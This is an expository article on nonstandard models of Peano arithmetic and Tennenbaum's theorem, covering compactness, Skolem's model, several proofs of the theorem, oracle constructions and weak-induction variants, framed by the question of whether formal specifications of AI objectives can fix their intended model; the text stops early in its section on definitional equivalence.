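# Can a formal specification fix its intended model? Tennenbaum's theorem and AI objectives written in first-order logic

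## Theories, models and the natural numbers

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what a program or an AI system must do. Whoever writes one has a structure in mind, such as a computer's memory, a road network, or the moments at which a machine acts. Model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which structures a given set of sentences fits. One of its older results is that sentences of first-order logic, the most common kind, often fit structures their author never thought of. The best-studied case is the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on).

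Suppose an engineer wants to reason about a machine that works in steps. The first is step 0. Every step has a next one, two different steps never have the same next step, and no step comes before step 0. The engineer adds rules for addition and multiplication to write claims such as "the machine has stopped by step 2n + 5". All these sentences are true of the natural numbers. Could they also all be true of something that contains a step no run of the machine, however long, would reach?

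### Languages, theories and models

A first-order language has basic symbols for particular objects, functions and relations. It also has variables, the equals sign, connectives such as "and", "not" and "if … then" (→), and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). It is called first-order because its quantifiers range over individual objects, not over sets of them. The engineer's opening rules need only two basic symbols, 0 for the initial step and S for the successor function, which takes each step to the next. The rule "Every step except step 0 follows some step" becomes ∀x(x ≠ 0 → ∃y x = S(y)).

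A theory is a set of sentences in such a language, taken as axioms. A structure is a collection of objects, with an object for each name in the language, a function for each function symbol and a relation for each relation symbol. A model of the theory is a structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. ("Model" here does not mean a trained AI system.) The intended model is the structure that the theory's author meant to describe.

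Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an introductory dialogue, has a simple example of an unintended model. The axioms are that every number has a successor, that numbers with the same successor are the same number, and that 0 is the only number that is not a successor. The natural numbers satisfy these axioms, but so does a structure made up of the natural numbers and three extra objects, A, B and C, where the successor of A is B, the successor of B is C, and the successor of C is A. For the engineer, this would be a clock with three extra moments, separate from ordinary time, that follow one another in a circle.

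Some differences between models are harmless. The even numbers, with S standing for "add two", also satisfy the axioms, but they are the natural numbers under other names. Pairing each n with 2n matches zero with zero and successors with successors. A pairing like this, which matches all the objects of one structure with all those of another and preserves what the basic symbols stand for, is an isomorphism. Isomorphic structures make exactly the same sentences true, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* point out, so any theory true in one is true in the other. A theory is categorical if all its models are isomorphic. The single sentence "there are exactly two objects", in a language with no basic symbols, is a categorical theory. The successor axioms are not categorical, because nothing in the natural numbers could be paired with the loop.

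### Peano arithmetic

The usual first-order theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its basic symbols are 0, S, + and ·, and its axioms, as Di Giorgio (2010), in *Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic*, lists them, are these (the first six hold for all x and y):

1. Zero is not a successor: S(x) ≠ 0.
2. Numbers with the same successor are equal: if S(x) = S(y), then x = y.
3. Adding zero changes nothing: x + 0 = x.
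4. Adding the successor of y gives the successor of the sum: x + S(y) = S(x + y).
5. Any number times zero is zero: x · 0 = 0.
6. Multiplying by the successor of y adds one more x to the product: x · S(y) = (x · y) + x.
7. [φ(0) and ∀x(φ(x) → φ(S(x)))] → ∀x φ(x), for every formula φ

Line 7 is the induction schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula φ of the language, and so infinitely many axioms. (If φ has other free variables, the axiom generalises over them.) Having infinitely many axioms is not a problem in practice, because checking whether a given sentence fits the pattern is a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

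Induction is what gets rid of the loop. Let φ(x) be the formula x ≠ SSSx, "x is not equal to itself plus three". The corresponding axiom is

[0 ≠ SSS0 and ∀x(x ≠ SSSx → Sx ≠ SSSSx)] → ∀x x ≠ SSSx.

Both conditions in the square brackets follow from the earlier axioms. Zero is not a successor, by axiom 1, so 0 ≠ SSS0. If Sx were equal to SSSSx, then x would equal SSSx by axiom 2, so whenever the formula holds of a number, it also holds of the next one. Hence no number equals itself plus three. A, B and C each do, so no model of PA contains them. The same argument rules out loops of every other length.

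The standard model of PA is the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication, or any structure isomorphic to them. A nonstandard model has elements larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Proving that such models exist requires a few general theorems about first-order logic.

### The theorems behind the construction

The main result of Kurt Gödel's 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, was the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that every sentence true in all models of a theory can be proved from its axioms. Equivalently, every consistent theory, meaning one from which no contradiction can be proved, has a model. This implies the compactness theorem, which states that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. If the whole set had no model, a contradiction could be proved from it.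 Because proofs are finite, that proof would use only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences would have no model either.

By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, first-order sentences with an infinite model also have a countable one, meaning a model whose elements can be listed, one for each natural number. The fractions are countable in this sense, and the real numbers are not. Leopold Löwenheim proved the theorem for single sentences in 1915, and Thoralf Skolem proved it for countable sets of sentences in 1922. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* also gives an upward version, by which such sentences have models of every larger infinite size. So no first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical, and PA has models with as many elements as there are real numbers. More interestingly, a model can be the wrong one even if it has no more elements than the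 natural numbers.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems depend on the notion of an algorithm. A function on the natural numbers is computable if some program, given any input, computes the value in a finite number of steps. In the 1930s Alan Turing made this precise with abstract devices now called Turing machines, and independent definitions by Gödel and Alonzo Church turned out to be equivalent. Some well-defined functions are not computable. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops on that input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that, given the text of any program p, stops exactly when p does not stop on its own text. Run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

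If a consistent theory includes a modest amount of arithmetic and an algorithm can recognise its axioms, then some sentence of its language can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second is that the consistency of such a theory cannot be proved from its own axioms, provided the theory includes slightly more arithmetic, as PA does.

### A number above all the numbers

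Add to the language of PA a new name, c, and add to its axioms an endless list of new ones:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Here 3 abbreviates SSS0, and x > y abbreviates "x = y + S(z) for some z". A finite part of this enlarged theory includes only finitely many of the new axioms, so some numeral is the largest in them, say 1,000. The ordinary numbers are a model of that part if c stands for 1,001. Any other finite part has a model in the same way, perhaps with a different number for c. By compactness the enlarged theory as a whole has a model, and by Löwenheim–Skolem it has a countable one, M.

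M still satisfies all the axioms of PA after we drop the name c from the language. But it also still contains the object that c named, which is greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. M is therefore not isomorphic to the natural numbers, because an isomorphism would have to pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, leaving no natural number to pair with that object. The natural numbers are a model of each finite part of the theory if c is chosen to suit that part, but no single choice works for every part.

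It may seem that induction ought to have prevented this. Being one of 0, 1, 2, … is a property that 0 has and that passes from each number to its successor, and yet c lacks it. But PA has an induction axiom only for those properties that some formula expresses. All of these axioms are true in M. It follows that no formula is true in M of exactly the standard elements, those which 0, 1, 2 and so on name. The engineer would like to add "and there are no other steps", and the language has no sentence for it. (Richard Dedekind's nineteenth-century axioms, which in effect quantify over all sets of numbers, are categorical, but they are not first-order.)

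Di Giorgio traces this short proof to a 1950 paper by the logician Leon Henkin. That is surprisingly late, since Gödel had the main ingredient by 1929. In the 1930s, Gödel reviewed Skolem's work on the subject and remarked that the incompleteness theorem already showed that no axiom system of this kind could single out the natural numbers. He did not mention the compactness argument.

### The shape of a nonstandard model

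The order of these models is the easy part to describe. The standard elements come first, because for each ordinary n there is a proof in PA that anything smaller than n + 1 is one of 0, 1, …, n. Let a be any nonstandard element. It has successors a + 1, a + 2 and so on. Since every number except 0 is a successor, it also has predecessors a − 1, a − 2 and so on. None of these predecessors is standard, because otherwise one could reach a by counting up from a standard element, and a would be standard too. So a belongs to a block of elements ordered like the integers.

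A model with one such block must have others. If a is a nonstandard element, then a + a is greater than a + n for every ordinary n, so it lies in a later block. We can also prove in PA that every number is even or odd, so some b satisfies b + b = a or b + b + 1 = a, and this b lies in an earlier nonstandard block. There is therefore no first or last nonstandard block. There is also a block between any two, because if x and y lie in different blocks, then half of x + y, rounded down if necessary, lies in a block between theirs. The Open Logic Project's *Models of PA* gives this argument as a textbook proposition.

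The blocks, like the rational numbers, therefore have a dense order with no first or last element. Georg Cantor proved that all countable orders of this kind are isomorphic, so every countable nonstandard model of PA has the same order: the natural numbers, followed by a copy of the integers for each rational number.

Countable nonstandard models of PA have the same order but can differ in how addition and multiplication behave. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* states that there are as many of these models as there are real numbers, and points to divisibility to show why. For any set of ordinary primes, compactness gives a countable model containing a nonstandard number whose ordinary prime divisors are exactly those in the set. There are uncountably many sets of primes, but each countable model can contain such numbers for only countably many of them, so there must be uncountably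 many models.

### Open structures and open sentences

Adding more true first-order axioms to PA cannot rule out nonstandard models. The strongest such extension is true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences true in the standard model. By the first incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can recognise any set of axioms from which exactly these sentences follow, so nobody will ever write such a theory down. Even if the engineer had it, it would still have nonstandard models. As before, we can add a constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite subset of the resulting theory is true in the natural numbers if c is large enough, so by compactness the whole theory has a model with an element greater than every ordinary number. Exactly the same first-order sentences of arithmetic are true in this model as in the natural numbers, but the two are not isomorphic.

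Embedding arithmetic in a larger body of mathematics, with real numbers and sets, does not help either. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes reject this "easy response" because compactness applies to the larger language too, so the set of all its true sentences still has models with nonstandard natural numbers.

A theory can therefore fall short of its author's intention in two ways, with different consequences. It may leave the structure open, meaning that it has models that are not isomorphic, or it may leave a sentence open, meaning that the sentence is true in some of its models and false in others. By the completeness theorem, the open sentences are exactly those that can be neither proved nor refuted from the theory. Isomorphic models agree on every sentence, so a theory that leaves a sentence open also leaves the structure open. The converse fails, since true arithmetic leaves no sentence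 open but still has nonstandard models. A simpler example, which fits on a page, is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this theory settles every sentence of its language, and the same construction with c shows that it has nonstandard models.

PA also leaves some sentences open, including the sentence that PA is consistent. Gödel showed how to give each proof a code number, which turns this sentence into the arithmetical claim that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction from PA. PA is consistent, since the natural numbers are a model of it, so by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove this claim. Adding the claim's negation, "PA is inconsistent", to PA therefore gives a consistent theory, which has a model. As the Open Logic Project's *Models of Arithmetic* explains, any such model is nonstandard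 and contains an element that satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of a contradiction". That element cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other standard number, because PA proves that each of those is not such a code.

The engineer could program the machine to go through the possible proofs in PA one by one and to stop if it finds a contradiction. It would run forever. In the model just described, however, "there is a step at which the machine has stopped" is true, and that step is nonstandard. If the machine had actually stopped at step 97, that it stopped there would be true in every model, because every model contains steps 0 to 97 and the calculation goes the same way in all of them.

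Some machines run forever even though PA has no proof that they never halt. Suppose instead that PA had such a proof for every machine that runs forever. Then we could decide whether any given machine halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts, since one or the other would eventually succeed. The answer would be correct because everything provable in PA is true of the natural numbers. But no algorithm solves the halting problem, so some of these proofs do not exist.

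A sentence that the axioms leave open is a more serious problem for someone writing a specification than a structure they leave open. True arithmetic leaves only the structure open. Every sentence of the language still has its intended truth value, so the extra steps make no difference that the language can express. But when the axioms leave a sentence open, two parties can accept all of them and still disagree about whether the machine ever stops.

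### Skolem's model of 1934

Skolem demonstrated the purer failure, in which a theory decides every sentence but still does not fix the structure. Felscher (1997), in *non-standard models*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes a 1929 passage in which Skolem examined the belief that induction characterises the numbers absolutely. Skolem observed that induction involves the notion of a propositional function, or of a set, and that a consistently formal mathematics must characterise that notion too by rules of inference. His 1933 paper constructed a nonstandard model for finite axiom systems. Skolem (1934), in *Über die Nicht-charakterisierbarkeit der Zahlenreihe mittels endlich oder abzählbar unendlich vieler Aussagen*, extended the result to any countable set of sentences about numbers, including true arithmetic.

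Skolem built the model out of the functions from natural numbers to natural numbers that formulas of arithmetic define, such as the constant functions, the identity function and the squaring function. There are countably many of these. They cannot always be ordered by size, because which of two functions is larger may keep changing as the argument grows. For example, the function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers alternates between equalling the constant function 0 and exceeding it. Skolem therefore compared the functions only along an increasing sequence of arguments, chosen so that the order of any two functions eventually stops changing.

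van Oosten (2013), in *Realizability with a Local Operator of A.M. Pitts*, outlines how to find such a sequence. Begin with the set of all natural numbers and bring in the functions one at a time. Each new function splits the current set into finitely many pieces, according to whether its value lies below those of the earlier functions, equals one of them, or falls between two or above them all. At least one piece is infinite; keep the first that is, and go on to the next function. Finally take a number from each of the sets in turn, always larger than the one before. Along this sequence any two definable functions settle down, after finitely many terms, to being equal or to one staying below the other.

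The elements of the model are the functions, and two functions count as the same element if they are equal from some point in the sequence onwards. Addition and multiplication work value by value. The constant functions represent the ordinary numbers. The identity function eventually exceeds every constant, so it is nonstandard. A formula is true of given elements exactly when it is true of their values at all but finitely many places in the sequence. A sentence mentions no particular elements, so it is true in the model if and only if it is true of the natural numbers.

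Skolem concluded that sentences of this kind "cannot distinguish this sequence from certain sequences of a higher order type", in the translation by Urquhart (2003), in *Order type of non-standard models*. It is less clear how far his scepticism went. Di Giorgio quotes a remark of 1929 in which Skolem wondered whether the categoricity of mathematics might be an illusion. But Gaifman, in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, contrasts Skolem's attitude to arithmetic with his attitude to set theory. In set theory, the existence of countable models encouraged him to doubt that anything is uncountable in an absolute sense. In arithmetic, he took the natural numbers for granted and blamed the formal system for failing to capture them. Gaifman's evidence is the wording of the 1934 theorem, which asserts that a system exists that is not isomorphic to "the system N of natural numbers".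 That reading of the theorem seems right, because one can call a model unintended only if one already has some grasp of the intended one. The theorem does not establish where that grasp comes from.

Skolem's method is also fairly explicit. It describes the model's elements and the operations on them, whereas the compactness argument shows only that a model exists. A computer still could not follow the method, because every stage requires finding out whether a definable set of numbers is infinite, and no algorithm can answer that in general. Kanovei, Katz and Mormann stress in *Tools, objects, and chimeras* (2012) that the sequence of arguments the comparison relies on is not even definable in arithmetic. If some formula did define it, another would define the function that is 1 at every second term of the sequence and 0 everywhere else, and that function would alternate between 1 and 0 along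 the sequence without ever settling. According to notes from the University of Birmingham, Skolem himself asked whether some other nonstandard model might be computable.

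## Tennenbaum's theorem and its proof

Stanley Tennenbaum answered Skolem's question in 1959 by proving that the standard model is the only computable model of PA. In any other countable model, no program can compute addition, and none can compute multiplication. Some philosophers have since used the theorem to argue that our ability to calculate fixes the natural numbers for us. The proof needs only a diagonal argument, the induction axioms and division with remainder.

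### What it means to compute a model

Programs can't operate directly on the elements of a nonstandard model, so we first have to give the elements labels. A structure with addition, multiplication and an order is computable if its elements can be paired one-to-one with the natural numbers so that programs can add, multiply and compare elements using those numbers as labels. *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Kaye, 2011) uses this definition; older texts use the word "recursive" instead of "computable". A label doesn't have to reflect the size of its element, so the label 7 might belong to an element greater than every ordinary number.

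A labelling turns the model's addition into a function on natural numbers, which we can write ⊕. If the elements labelled 3 and 8 have a sum labelled 5, then 3 ⊕ 8 = 5. Every countable nonstandard model has a huge number of labellings, and the theorem covers all of them:

Let M be a countable nonstandard model of PA. Under no labelling of M is addition computable, and under no labelling is multiplication computable.

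The requirement that each element have only one label is essential. Suppose the labels were instead all the expressions built from 0, S, +, · and a stock of extra names. A program could then add s and t simply by writing "s + t". The completeness theorem yields nonstandard models whose elements all have names of this kind. As Hermes and Kirst (2024) explain in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, these models are not counterexamples to Tennenbaum's theorem, because no program can decide which expressions name the same element.

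Before 1959, Andrzej Mostowski had shown that no nonstandard model is computable if the language has a basic symbol for every primitive recursive function (roughly, every function that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start). Georg Kreisel, reviewing Mostowski's paper, remarked that the question was still open for a language with only addition and multiplication. Tennenbaum presented the solution at a meeting in Monterey, California, in April 1959 and published it as a one-page abstract. In it he wrote "provable" without naming a theory, and Kaye presumes he meant provable in PA.

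Mostowski had hoped that logicians could prove some classical problems about numbers unsolvable from the axioms by building, more or less by hand, nonstandard models with suitable properties. Tennenbaum's theorem was a disappointment for this programme because it implies that anyone who built such a model of PA would have no algorithm for addition in it.

### Coding a set by its primes

A single number can code a finite set of numbers. If we number the primes from zero, then p₀ = 2, p₁ = 3, p₂ = 5, p₃ = 7 and p₄ = 11. The number 110 = 2 × 5 × 11 codes the set {0, 2, 4}, because the primes that divide it are p₀, p₂ and p₄.

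To check whether 2 is in the set, we divide 110 by p₂, which is 5. Since 110 = 22 + 22 + 22 + 22 + 22, the remainder is 0, and 2 is in the set. To check whether 1 is in the set, we divide 110 by p₁, which is 3. Since 110 = 36 + 36 + 36 + 1 + 1, the remainder is 2, and 1 is not in the set. Both checks use only addition once we have the quotients 22 and 36, which we can find by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until one fits.

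Every ordinary number except 0 has finitely many prime divisors, so it codes a finite set. A nonstandard element can be divisible by infinitely many ordinary primes, in which case it codes an infinite set of ordinary numbers. The proof shows that every nonstandard model has an element that codes a set no program can decide. A program that computed the model's addition could decide that set by division, so no such program exists.

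### Two sets that no program can separate

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let A be the set of numbers n such that program n, when run on input n, stops with output 0. Let B be the set of numbers n for which it stops with output 1. The two sets have no members in common. Both are listable: for each set, a program can print its members by running more and more of the numbered programs for more and more steps. A number that has not yet appeared may still appear later.

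A set separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. Many sets do, including A itself, but none of them is computable. Suppose that C were a computable set separating A from B. Then some program s would output 1 on every number in C and 0 on every number outside it, so on input s it would output either 1 or 0. If it outputs 1, then s is in C, but s is also in B by the definition of B, and C contains nothing from B. If it outputs 0, then s is outside C, but s is in A by the definition of A, and C contains all of A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such C exists.

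### A separating set inside the model

Let M be any countable nonstandard model of PA. We can describe program runs in arithmetic by giving each finished run a code number, as Gödel did for proofs. Write A(n, k) for the formula "some number below k codes a run of program n on input n that ends with output 0", and B(n, k) for the corresponding formula with output 1. A(n, k) then means "n has turned up in A by stage k". For any ordinary natural numbers n and k, a finite calculation settles whether each formula is true, and PA proves the formula if it is true and its negation if it is false. The formulas therefore have the same truth values in M as in the natural numbers for these n and k.

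The proof next uses the formula "no n below k satisfies both A(n, k) and B(n, k)". This is true of every ordinary k, because no program gives two different outputs on the same run. A finite calculation confirms it for each k, so it is true in M of every standard element. By a principle called overspill, it is then also true in M of some nonstandard element. Otherwise it would be true of exactly the standard elements, and induction rules out any such formula.

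So there is a nonstandard element K such that, in M, no n below K satisfies both A(n, K) and B(n, K). Let C be the set of ordinary numbers n for which A(n, K) is true in M. This set separates A from B:

- If n is in A, the run that ends with output 0 has an ordinary code number. Every ordinary number is below K, so A(n, K) is true in M, and n is in C.
- If n is in B, then B(n, K) is true in M for the same reason. By the choice of K, A(n, K) is then false, and n is not in C.

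It follows that C is not computable.

C can have members that are not in A. Program n may run forever on the input n while M contains a nonstandard element that satisfies the formula for "code of a run that ends with output 0", just as a search for a contradiction in PA can "stop" at a nonstandard step. For the same reason, a direct appeal to the halting problem does not prove the theorem, as Smith (2014) explains in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*. That strategy is to find an element of M that codes the set of programs that stop on their own number, and conclude that a program for addition would solve the halting problem. But such an element codes the programs for which "stops" is true in M. Some of those may never stop, and the unsolvability of the halting problem does not rule out a program that decides this larger set. The proof with A and B avoids this problem because C separates A from B however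 M treats the programs in neither set, and no separating set is computable.

### Storing the set in one element

For any ordinary number m, the members of C below m form a finite set, and the product of the corresponding primes codes it. (We may have no way to work out which primes these are, but the product exists.) So the following formula is true in M of every standard m:

There is a b such that, for every n below m, pₙ divides b if and only if A(n, K).

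By overspill, it also holds for some nonstandard m. Let b be a witness for this m. Every standard n is below m, so for each standard n, the prime pₙ divides b exactly when n is in C. The single element b of M therefore codes all of C. It must be nonstandard, because C is infinite (all finite sets are computable) and the only standard element with infinitely many prime divisors is 0, which would code the set of all numbers.

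### Deciding the set by addition

Suppose some labelling of M makes its addition ⊕ computable. Then the following program decides, for any ordinary number n, whether n is in C.

1. Find the prime pₙ, and call it p.
2. Go through the labels q = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each one compute q ⊕ q ⊕ … ⊕ q, with p copies of q.
3. Compare the result with the label of b. Then add the model's element 1 to it, up to p − 1 times, comparing again each time.
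4. Stop at the first match. If it came before any 1 was added, answer that n is in C. Otherwise answer that n is not in C.

PA proves that every number b can be divided by every nonzero number p, with a unique quotient q and a unique remainder r smaller than p. This therefore holds in M, even when b is nonstandard. Since p is an ordinary number, p · q is the sum of p copies of q, and r must be one of 0, 1, …, p − 1. So the search always ends, and only one remainder is possible. That remainder is 0 exactly when p divides b, that is, when n is in C.

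The program has to contain the labels of two elements, b and 1. We may not know how to find these labels, but each is a particular natural number, so the program exists. It decides C, which contradicts the fact that no program can. Hence no labelling of M makes addition computable, which completes the proof.

The same argument, applied to exponents, shows that multiplication in M is not computable either. PA can define powers of 2 and prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, so M has an element 2ᵇ. If b = p · q + r, then 2ᵇ is the product of p copies of 2^q and r copies of 2. Given a program for multiplication, we could therefore search for an x such that p copies of x and fewer than p copies of 2 multiply to 2ᵇ. Any such x divides a power of 2 and is therefore a power of 2 itself, so the number of extra 2s must be the remainder r.

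### A shorter proof and its machine-checked relatives

Hermes and Kirst give a quicker proof of the same conclusion, taken from a textbook by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey. Suppose again that addition is computable under some labelling, and let D be the set of numbers n such that pₙ does not divide the element labelled n. The division search decides D, so D is computable. By overspill, every computable set is coded by some element of M. Let d be the label of an element that codes D. Then p_d divides this element if and only if d is in D, which by the definition of D holds if and only if p_d does not divide it, a contradiction.

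Hermes and Kirst checked this proof and three others with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. They worked in constructive type theory, where proving that something exists generally means showing how to construct it, and where every definable function is computable. They took as an axiom a form of Church's thesis, which says that every function on the natural numbers is computable. In ordinary set theory this is false, because of the halting problem. Under this axiom every model's operations are computable, so their version of the theorem doesn't need to mention computability. The theory is Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but a logic without the general principle that every sentence is either true or false.

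Proofs that mathematicians usually treat as interchangeable need different assumptions in this setting. Both the diagonal proof and the proof by inseparable sets need Markov's principle, which states that a search that cannot go on forever must eventually succeed. They also need a way to decide whether two elements of the model are equal. A version by Henning Makholm needs neither. It replaces A and B with two formulas that Heyting arithmetic proves have no common instance, so overspill is not needed to extend their disjointness beyond the standard numbers. This version does rely on a lemma that Hermes and Kirst had not yet checked in the proof assistant, which is that Heyting arithmetic can prove the coding result. All the variants of the theorem together take up about 800 of the development's roughly 3,600 lines of code.

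The fourth proof, due to David McCarty, assumes Markov's principle and also that every relation that pairs each input with exactly one output is given by a function. It follows that every model of Heyting arithmetic is standard, so a first-order theory of arithmetic is categorical. However, the second assumption contradicts classical logic when combined with Church's thesis. A mathematician who accepts classical logic will say that the nonstandard models still exist and that McCarty's assumptions only hide them.

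### Computing with an oracle

A program could build a nonstandard model of PA if it had an oracle for the halting problem, a device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. This gives one measure of how far nonstandard models are from computable. The program would start with the axioms of PA and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, then go through all the sentences of the language in turn. It would accept each sentence that is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise accept its negation. The oracle can check consistency by determining whether a search for a contradiction ever stops. Whenever the program accepts a sentence of the form "there is an x such that …", it also introduces a name for one such x.

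The elements of the model are the names, with duplicates removed. To add a and b, the program searches for a name d for which it accepts "a + b = d". This is the usual proof of the completeness theorem, carried out by a machine with help. *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (2026) uses it under the name "computable completeness theorem".

The construction cannot work without the oracle, and this gives another proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Suppose some program could decide a complete and consistent set of sentences that includes PA. The construction would then yield a computable model without an oracle. That model would be nonstandard, because no program decides which sentences are true of the natural numbers, so it would contradict Tennenbaum's theorem. Kaye likewise presents Tennenbaum's theorem as a model-theoretic counterpart to J. Barkley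 Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem.

The construction works with an oracle for any complete and consistent extension of PA, which can be weaker than an oracle for the halting problem. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that some of these oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs that consult them is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle cannot solve the ordinary halting problem. *The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023) uses their result to obtain a nonstandard model computable with a low oracle.

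The set C also gives a lower limit on how strong an oracle must be to compute a nonstandard model of PA. Given an oracle for the addition of such a model, the division search computes a set that separates A from B. By another result of Jockusch and Soare, an oracle for such a set is enough to compute a complete and consistent extension of PA. So the oracles that can compute some nonstandard model of PA are exactly those that can compute such an extension. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) notes that some non-computable oracles are not strong enough to do this.

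Nonstandard models of true arithmetic are much harder to compute. The sentence "program n stops on input n" may be true in M even if the program never stops, but a model of true arithmetic makes exactly the same sentences true as the natural numbers do, including this one for each ordinary n. The argument that Smith rejects for PA therefore works here, and some element codes the halting problem. Each set that a formula of arithmetic defines is likewise coded by some element. An oracle for addition in such a model would decide all of these sets, so no single formula of arithmetic could define that oracle. Skolem's model of 1934 is of this kind, so it would be hard to compute with however it was constructed.

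### Addition without multiplication

The theorem would fail if PA were much weaker. For example, a computer could calculate in the structure made up of all expressions qX + z, where q is a non-negative rational number, z is an integer, and z is not negative when q is 0. Addition works term by term, so (½X + 3) + (2X − 5) = 2½X − 2. The expression with the larger q is greater, and if the q values are equal, the one with the larger z is greater. The expressions with q = 0 are the ordinary numbers, and X is greater than all of them.

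It is a nonstandard model of Presburger's theory of addition, and every sentence about addition that is true of the natural numbers is true in it. Apart from simple laws of addition and order, the main thing to check is that every element can be divided by every ordinary positive number n, with a remainder smaller than n. (*Shepherdson's theorems for fragments of open induction* (Glivická and Glivický, 2017) states the corresponding test for structures that also have multiplication.) To divide qX + z by n, divide q exactly and z with a remainder. For example, 3X + 7 = 2(1½X + 3) + 1. The coefficient q has to range over the fractions because, if only whole multiples of X were allowed, X would be neither even nor odd.

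These expressions, with one block for each positive rational q, have the same order as every countable nonstandard model of PA, so we can label the elements of any such model with expressions qX + z that preserve the order. A program can then compare any two elements and find the successor of each. Smith notes that the order of a nonstandard model can be computable, and this argument shows that the order of a countable one always is, under a suitable labelling. The engineer's computer could therefore put the nonstandard steps of a machine in order and move from one to the next. It could not find the step that comes a steps after step b, for arbitrary a and b, because the model's addition does not match the addition of the labels.

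No choice of multiplication can turn the expressions qX + z into a model of PA. This follows from Tennenbaum's theorem, since their addition is computable, but we can also see it directly. An ordinary prime divides qX + z exactly when it divides z. If z is 0, every ordinary prime divides the expression; otherwise, only finitely many do. So the only sets these expressions code are the finite sets and the set of all numbers. However, every nonstandard model of PA has, by overspill, an element divisible by p₀, p₂, p₄ and so on but not by p₁, p₃, p₅ and so on.

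This example is an instance of a general result. A structure is recursively saturated if, whenever a program can list infinitely many conditions on an element and any finitely many of them can be met together, some element meets them all. The conditions "p₀ divides x", "p₁ does not divide x", "p₂ divides x" and so on form such a list, but no expression qX + z meets them all, so the model in the example is not recursively saturated. Enayat (2026) reports in *Hamid Lessan's Models of Arithmetic* that Lessan proved in a 1978 dissertation that a countable nonstandard model of Presburger's theory can be given a multiplication that makes it a model of PA if and only if it is recursively saturated. Don Jensen and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht had found the same result independently.

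### Weak induction

A theory with multiplication can also have computable nonstandard models. In 1964 John Shepherdson constructed one for the theory that has addition and multiplication but allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Its elements are expressions such as √2·X³ − 5X^½ + 4. The exponents may be fractions. The constant term must be an ordinary integer, but the other coefficients can be any real algebraic numbers, which are the real roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. The model contains 0 and every such expression whose leading coefficient is positive. Programs can calculate exactly with algebraic numbers, so they can add, multiply and compare these expressions.

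A formula without quantifiers can only compare polynomials, and such a comparison changes its truth value only at their roots. If the formula is true of 0 and false of some larger element, it changes from true to false at some root r. If the model contains an integer part of r (a largest element not above r), the formula is true at or near that element and false one step later. The formula therefore doesn't always pass from an element to its successor, so its induction axiom is true. Shepherdson's model contains all the integer parts it needs, because rounding down a root's constant term gives its integer part (after subtracting 1 if the constant term was already whole and the terms after it are negative). Glivická and Glivický also give the converse, that quantifier-free induction holds in a structure of this kind only if it contains all these integer parts.

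Several classical theorems of number theory fail in this model. If x = √2·X and y = X, then x² = 2y², so the square root of 2 is a ratio of two "whole numbers". Since X³ + X³ = (∛2·X)³, Fermat's Last Theorem fails for exponent 3. X is the square of X^½, which is the square of X^¼, and so on without end. No element beyond the ordinary numbers is prime, so Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime also fails. Quantifier-free induction alone therefore cannot prove any of these theorems. Mostowski had wanted results of this kind, but for the full axioms.

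Later work has narrowed the gap between Shepherdson's theory and PA from both sides. Berarducci and Otero (1996), in *A recursive nonstandard model of normal open induction*, built a computable nonstandard model with arbitrarily large primes, in which the square root of 2 is no longer a ratio. Kenneth McAloon showed in 1982 that neither addition nor multiplication can be computable in a nonstandard model if induction holds for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every y below x". Wilmers (1985), in *Bounded existential induction*, proved that Tennenbaum's theorem still holds when induction is limited to formulas of the form "some numbers below a given bound solve a given polynomial equation". Kaye's *Diophantine problems* describes the remaining gap as still largely unexplored.

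All of these escapes lose some of what PA can prove. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (Pakhomov, 2022) presents one that loses none of it and only replaces the basic symbols.

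## How the theorem depends on the choice of basic symbols

Tennenbaum's theorem is about addition and multiplication because these are the basic operations of PA. A theory with the same content could use other basic symbols and define addition and multiplication from them. Whether that theory has a computable nonstandard model depends on which symbols it uses.

### The same theory in other symbols

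Textbooks differ slightly over the symbols of PA. Some have a symbol for successor where others have one for 1. This makes no difference, because the successor of x is x + 1, and 1 is the successor of 0. Logicians call two such theories definitionally equivalent. A definitional extension of a theory adds new symbols, each defined in terms of the old ones, and proves nothing new in the old language. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if, once we have renamed any symbols they share, a single theory is a definitional extension of both.

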